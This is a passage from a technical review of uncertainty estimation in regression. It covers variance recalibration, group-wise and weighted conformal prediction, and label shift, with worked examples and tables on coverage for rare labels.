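*Selective Prediction Intervals* (2026) calls selective regression "comparatively unexplored" and notes that most existing methods apply a threshold to an uncertainty score after training. Dombry and Zaoui (2025), in *Distributional regression with reject option*, use the expected CRPS of the forecast as the score. For a Gaussian forecast, this is σ/√π, so their rule declines the same cases as a threshold on σ. Their method controls the overall share of declined cases without assumptions about the data's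 distribution, but it doesn't control how those cases divide between groups.

Lawal and colleagues suggest using conformal risk control to decide when to abstain. This method uses held-out data to keep the expected value of a chosen loss below a limit, and the loss could penalise both errors and abstentions. Its guarantee, like the coverage guarantee, requires exchangeable data and holds only on average.

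*Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) raises the opposite concern about classifiers that help people make decisions. Uncertainty is often concentrated in under-represented groups, so the decision-maker sees fewer predictions for those groups. Even if every accepted prediction is good, people whose cases the system declines depend on whatever replaces the prediction, such as a human review that may be slower or less accurate.

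## Correcting the variance after training

If σ is wrong for rare labels, developers can try using held-out data to correct it after training, without changing the predicted mean. The simplest correction multiplies σ by the same factor in every case, and the most demanding ones correct each range of labels separately.

### One multiplier for every case

σ scaling, the first of HypUC's two corrections, multiplies every predicted σ by one number s. Levi and colleagues used it on learned variances. Laves, Ihler and colleagues (2020), in *Well-Calibrated Regression Uncertainty in Medical Imaging with Deep Learning*, extended it to a total variance that includes the disagreement between dropout predictions. If rᵢ is the error on held-out case i, the NLL of m held-out cases is, up to a constant,

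m log s + (1/(2s²)) Σᵢ rᵢ²/σᵢ².

The slope with respect to s is m/s − (1/s³) Σᵢ rᵢ²/σᵢ², which is zero when

s² = (1/m) Σᵢ rᵢ²/σᵢ².

Suppose the ratio of squared error to predicted variance averages 1 for 950 common cases and 9 for 50 rare ones. Then s² = (950 × 1 + 50 × 9)/1,000 = 1.4. Multiplying the variances by s² makes them 40% too large for the common cases, where they were right before, and leaves them about 6.4 times too small for the rare ones. If the errors are normal, coverage of the 90% intervals rises from 90% to 95% for common cases and from 42% to 48% for rare ones. Overall coverage rises from 88% to 93%, above the 90% target, but the intervals still miss about half of the rare cases.

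Selective prediction gains nothing, because the order of the variances stays the same.

In a larger study, *Recalibration of Aleatoric and Epistemic Regression Uncertainty in Medical Imaging*, Laves, Ihler and colleagues (2021) tested three networks on each of four medical datasets. The predicted uncertainty was too small in all twelve combinations, with s between 1.26 and 3.98. Before scaling, the 90% intervals from one network that estimates children's ages from hand scans contained only about 50% of the true ages. After scaling, the 99% intervals contained about 99% of true values in every combination, though some lower-level intervals became too wide. These figures are averages over whole test sets, so rare labels hardly affect them.

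The study also tested a small neural network as a more flexible correction. On the smallest dataset, with 600 calibration images, the network raised one model's calibration error from 0.11 to 0.36. The error rose only to 0.15 with σ scaling, which fits a single number and so is hard to overfit.

As Laves and colleagues declined more of the uncertain hand scans, the error fell steadily with the scaled dropout uncertainties but at first rose with an ensemble's. They attribute this to the ensemble's poorer calibration, but scaling can't change which cases a model declines when it declines a fixed share of them, so the dropout uncertainties must have ranked the errors better. Scaling didn't solve the problem of shift either, since the network's uncertainty rose only slightly when it received images of breast tissue instead of hands.

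### New variance outputs fitted to held-out errors

A single multiplier keeps whatever pattern of variances the network has learned. Jordahn and colleagues learn a new pattern instead:

1. Train an ordinary network on squared error and freeze it.
2. Run held-out examples through it and record the internal features z_l(x) at several layers l.
3. For each layer, fit weights w_l for a variance σ_l²(x) = softplus(w_lᵀz_l(x)), using the NLL of the held-out errors. The softplus function, log(1 + eᵗ), keeps the variance positive.
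4. Average the resulting Gaussians. They all have the same mean, so the combined variance is the average of the σ_l²(x).

The network hasn't memorised the held-out labels, so its errors on them are realistic in size. The intermediate layers matter because the last layer may have discarded information about noise, such as blur. In the experiments, variances based on the last layer alone often generalised poorly.

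The table compares test NLLs, again after rescaling the jointly trained networks' variances on the same held-out data.

| Target | Constant variance | NLL | β-NLL | Faithful | Fitted to held-out errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age (UTKFace) | 3.43 | 3.37 | 3.32 | 3.60 | 3.25 |
| Internal energy of molecules (QM9) | −2.85 | −2.93 | −2.86 | −2.32 | −3.46 |
| Polarisability of molecules (QM9) | −0.41 | −1.36 | −1.40 | −0.67 | −1.04 |
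| California house prices | 0.663 | 0.546 | 0.434 | 0.494 | 0.519 |
| Release year of songs | 3.60 | 3.38 | 3.35 | 3.38 | 3.36 |

The new method had the best NLL on nine of the ten QM9 properties. The exception was polarisability, where the frozen network's mean was also much less accurate than those of the jointly trained networks. On four energy properties, the new method was the only one that gave different molecules different, well-calibrated variances, so it can improve the ranking of the variances as well as their scale. For one of these properties, it needed only 200 held-out molecules to beat the jointly trained networks.

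It also works on models too large to retrain. Jordahn and colleagues applied it to two chemistry models trained on 100 million molecules, using 10,000 held-out molecules. Compared with a constant variance, it lowered the NLL from 0.290 to −1.36 for one model and from −0.354 to −1.94 for the other. When they removed the most uncertain molecules first, the error fell almost as fast as with a perfect ranking.

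For rare labels, the benefit depends on whether the features separate the rare cases from the common ones. Suppose all 1,000 cases in the earlier example start with the same σ. If the features separate the two groups, the new output can learn a variance nine times as large for the rare cases. If they don't, it can at best multiply every variance by 1.4, as σ scaling does. The method also has few rare cases to learn from, since a random held-out set is as skewed as the training set. If 5% of cases are rare, 200 held-out examples include about ten of them.

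To test for shift, Jordahn and colleagues used the variance to tell QM9 molecules from those in another dataset, Alchemy. The method did about as well as joint training, but they didn't test whether the variance matched the errors on the unfamiliar molecules.

### Separate conformal thresholds

Group-wise conformal prediction, also called Mondrian, sorts the held-out cases into groups and computes a threshold for each. If the held-out and new cases in a group are exchangeable, coverage is at least 90% within that group, not just on average across all cases, however poor σ is. *Reliable uncertainty quantification for 2D/3D anatomical landmark localization using multi-output conformal prediction* (2025) notes that each group has fewer calibration cases, so coverage within a group may vary more around the target.

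This works for groups that a user can identify before making the prediction, such as polar weather stations. A larger threshold for such a group moves all its cases up the list of cases to decline but doesn't change their order within the group.

Groups can also be ranges of the predicted value, as in HypUC, but an eighty-year-old who looks sixty then gets the interval for sixty.

Calibrating by true label can cover this person too. *Macro Mondrian Conformal Risk Control* (2026) notes that this requires one threshold per class and is infeasible for continuous labels. A few broad label regions avoid the problem, though the guarantee then holds for each region and not for each age. The prediction set is

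C(x) = {y : |y − μ(x)| ≤ q(y)},

where q(y) is the threshold for the region that contains y. The set contains the true age whenever the error is within the threshold for that age's region. Coverage is therefore at least 90% in each region, even though nobody knows a new person's region in advance.

The drawback is that the sets become larger for everyone. In the earlier example with two kinds of photograph, the network predicts 70 for 50 of the 60 eighty-year-olds and 60.2 for the other ten. Covering 90% of the eighty-year-olds requires a threshold of 19.8 years, so the prediction set for every photograph that looks sixty must include 80, although only ten of the 1,000 people in those photographs are eighty.

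The evidence for calibration by label comes from classification. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) tested it on 15 imbalanced datasets with a coverage target of 90%. Class-wise thresholds gave the rare class average coverage of 92.2%, while a single threshold did significantly worse. There appears to be no comparable test of calibration by regions of a continuous label.

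### Intervals from 20 calibration cases

A validation set the size of AgeDB-DIR's test set has about 21 faces per year of age. With 20 calibration cases, the threshold for 90% intervals is the second-largest error, because 0.9 × (20 + 1) = 18.9, which rounds up to the 19th error in increasing order.

Averaged over many calibration sets of 20, coverage is 19/21, or 90.5%, but about 7% of these sets give a true coverage below 80%. If the errors are normal with a standard deviation of 15 years, the interval extends about 26 years to each side on average, only 7% more than with unlimited data. But in nine out of ten calibration sets, this distance is between 19 and 35 years.

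A 95% interval uses the largest of the 20 errors, and any coverage level above 20/21, or 95.2%, requires an infinite interval. *Extreme Conformal Prediction* (2025) uses extreme-value statistics to estimate thresholds beyond the largest observed error, but these estimates rely on assumptions about how likely very large errors are, which are hard to test with only 20 cases.

Intervals get wider still if the same few labelled cases also have to train the model. In *Distribution-Free Prediction Sets for Regression under Target Shift*, Yi, Tang and Wang (2025) took both training and calibration cases from one labelled set, using simulated data with a nonlinear relation between input and label. The average width of the 90% interval was 5.75 with 20 labelled cases, 3.81 with 50 and 2.92 with 500. The reported coverages suggest that half of the cases went to calibration, so 20 calibration cases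 would mean 40 labelled cases and a width between 3.81 and 5.75.

### Why no method can promise coverage for every input

Making the groups smaller and smaller doesn't lead to exact coverage at every input. *Conformal Prediction Sets with Improved Conditional Coverage using Trust Scores* (Kaur, Jordan and Alaa, 2025) also calls such coverage impossible without assumptions about the data.

The reason is that inputs such as photographs almost never occur twice. Suppose a method guarantees 90% coverage for every face in every possible population. In one population, all errors are small. A second population differs only in faces almost identical to one particular face, whose labels vary enormously. These faces are so rare that the held-out data almost certainly contain none of them. The held-out data therefore look the same for both populations, and the method gives this face the same interval.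 For the guarantee to hold, that interval must be wide enough for the second population even when the data come from the first. The same reasoning applies to any face and any amount of variation, so only unlimited intervals would be safe.

*Conformal Prediction Assessment* shows that with a misspecified model, coverage at a given input can stay far from the target even with unlimited data. Suppose the errors have a standard deviation of 1 for half of the inputs and 3 for the other half, and every interval has the same width. An interval of ±3.85 has 90% coverage overall, but almost 100% for the first half and 80% for the second. Conformal calibration can set the average width correctly, but the width will only vary correctly between inputs if σ is good.

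### Weights for a different population

Weighted conformal prediction gives more weight to held-out cases that are more common in the new population. The threshold is the smallest score q for which cases with scores up to q carry at least 90% of the total weight, where the total includes the new case's weight.

*Conformal Bayes for Two-Sided Censored Gaussian Regression under Label Shift* (2026) describes the weights for both kinds of shift. Under covariate shift, the weight is the density of the input in the new population divided by its density in the old one, which unlabelled inputs are enough to estimate. Under label shift, the weight is the corresponding ratio for the label,

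w(y) = frequency of y in the new population / frequency of y in the old one.

With correct weights, average coverage in the new population is at least 90%, but coverage for rare labels can still be lower. The table shows the conformal methods applied to the earlier 950 common and 50 rare cases, assuming normal errors and using the score |y − μ|/σ.

| Correction | 90% interval | Coverage, common cases | Coverage, rare cases | Extra knowledge required |
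|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | ±1.64σ | 90% | 42% | none |
| σ scaling | ±1.95σ | 95% | 48% | none |
| One conformal threshold | ±1.77σ | 92% | 45% | none |
| Weighted for a population that is half rare | ±3.85σ | almost 100% | 80% | new label frequencies |
| Separate groups | ±1.64σ common, ±4.93σ rare | 90% | 90% | each case's group |

Weighting nearly doubles coverage for rare cases, but it makes all intervals more than twice as wide and leaves coverage for rare cases ten points below the target. It also makes the threshold less stable, because the 50 rare cases carry half of the weight and the 1,000 cases are therefore equivalent to about 190 equally weighted ones. Calibrating on a balanced validation set, such as the one in AgeDB-DIR, has a similar effect on the intervals.

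### Estimating the weights without new labels

The new label frequencies are usually unknown. In *Conformal Prediction for Molecular Properties under Label Shift*, Lee, Jadamba and colleagues (2026) sort solubility values into bins and estimate each bin's frequency from the model's predictions for unlabelled molecules. In a follow-up, *Split Conformal Prediction with Label-Shift-Adjusted Bayesian Scores*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) also correct the forecast. They assume that the ratio of new to old label frequencies is proportional to exp(βy), which turns a Gaussian forecast with mean μ and variance σ² into one with mean μ + βσ² and the same variance. With β = −0.5 and σ = 1.2, the mean moves down by 0.72. If σ² is too small for unusual molecules, their means move too little.

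Yi and colleagues look for weights that make the old inputs resemble the new ones, without relying on predicted labels. They also use a score based on the whole estimated distribution, which can narrow the intervals. The table compares results at a target of 90%.

| Data | Shift | Unweighted coverage | Unweighted width | Weighted coverage | Weighted width |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, linear (Yi and colleagues) | labels rise by 1 on average | 80.6% | 2.31 | 89.6% | 2.20 |
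| Simulated, nonlinear (Yi and colleagues) | labels rise by 1 on average | 78.1% | 2.94 | 90.0% | 2.85 |
| Simulated, nonlinear (Yi and colleagues) | labels concentrate around 1 | 99.5% | 4.46 | 90.2% | 1.75 |
| Solubility, binned weights (Lee and colleagues) | towards low solubility | below target | not given | 78.2% to 89.9% | 3.17 to 5.16 |
| Solubility, corrected forecast (Lee and colleagues) | towards low solubility | not given | not given | 88.4% | 4.98 |

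In the binned method, coverage depended on the estimator and the number of bins, and a user without new labels couldn't have checked which setting was right. In the follow-up, weighted intervals around the uncorrected predictions were 5.82 wide and had 88.0% coverage. Intervals around the corrected forecast were 3.84 wide without a shift and 30% wider with one. The standard deviation of coverage between random splits also rose from about 1 percentage point to 4.

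The solubility studies created the shift by resampling one dataset according to its labels, so the assumption behind the weights held by design. Yi and colleagues also tested real data from intensive care, predicting a severity score from 0 to 24. The shift was from patients with private, government or self-paid insurance to patients on Medicare or Medicaid. Race violated the label-shift assumption, so they made predictions separately for five racial groups. Coverage was 83% to 89% without weights and 89% to 92% with them. The training data included some labelled patients from the new population. All these results are averages over the new population, so they don't show coverage for its rarest labels.

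Estimating weights from predicted labels is riskiest where rare labels are hard to recognise. In the earlier example, where the labels are standard normal and the measurement noise has the same variance, the ideal prediction is half the measurement. If all labels rise by 1, the predictions rise by only 0.5. In Yi and colleagues' guarantee, the coverage bound falls by half the average absolute error in the weights, so an average error of 0.2 lowers a 90% guarantee to 80%.

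Even the correct weights can produce useless intervals. *Conformal Bayes under Continuous Label Shift* (Choi, 2026) shows that exact prediction sets are unbounded whenever the weights are proportional to exp(βy) and β isn't zero. A candidate label far enough in the direction of the shift has such a large weight that the method can never reject it. With 1,000 calibration cases, standard normal labels and β = 1, this happens for every label above about 5.2. Practical methods avoid this by leaving out or approximating the new case's own weight, but they lose the exact guarantee. Choi instead calibrates for a range of plausible shifts. This can protect against a wrong estimate of the shift, but it makes the intervals wider and can still fail if the true shift lies outside the range.

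### Which corrections need labelled rare cases

Methods that work "without labels" need no labels from the new population, but they still need labelled rare cases in the held-out data. They only reweight the errors on held-out cases, so if no held-out image has 190 cells, reweighting gives no estimate of the network's error on such images. Yi and colleagues therefore assume that every label range in the new population also occurs in the old one.

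When only a few labels from the new population are available, adding data from the old population can narrow the intervals. In the simulation where 20 labelled cases alone gave intervals 5.75 wide, adding 2,000 labelled cases from the old population and 1,000 unlabelled cases from the new one reduced the width to 2.97, with coverage of 89.8%.

*How Synthetic Labels Improve Conformal Prediction* (2026) instead combines a few trusted labels with many from an auxiliary labeller, such as another model, to learn how interval width should vary with the input. How well this works for rare labels depends on how good the labeller is. If it makes the same mistakes on eighty-year-olds as the network does, only trusted labels for eighty-year-olds can reveal them.
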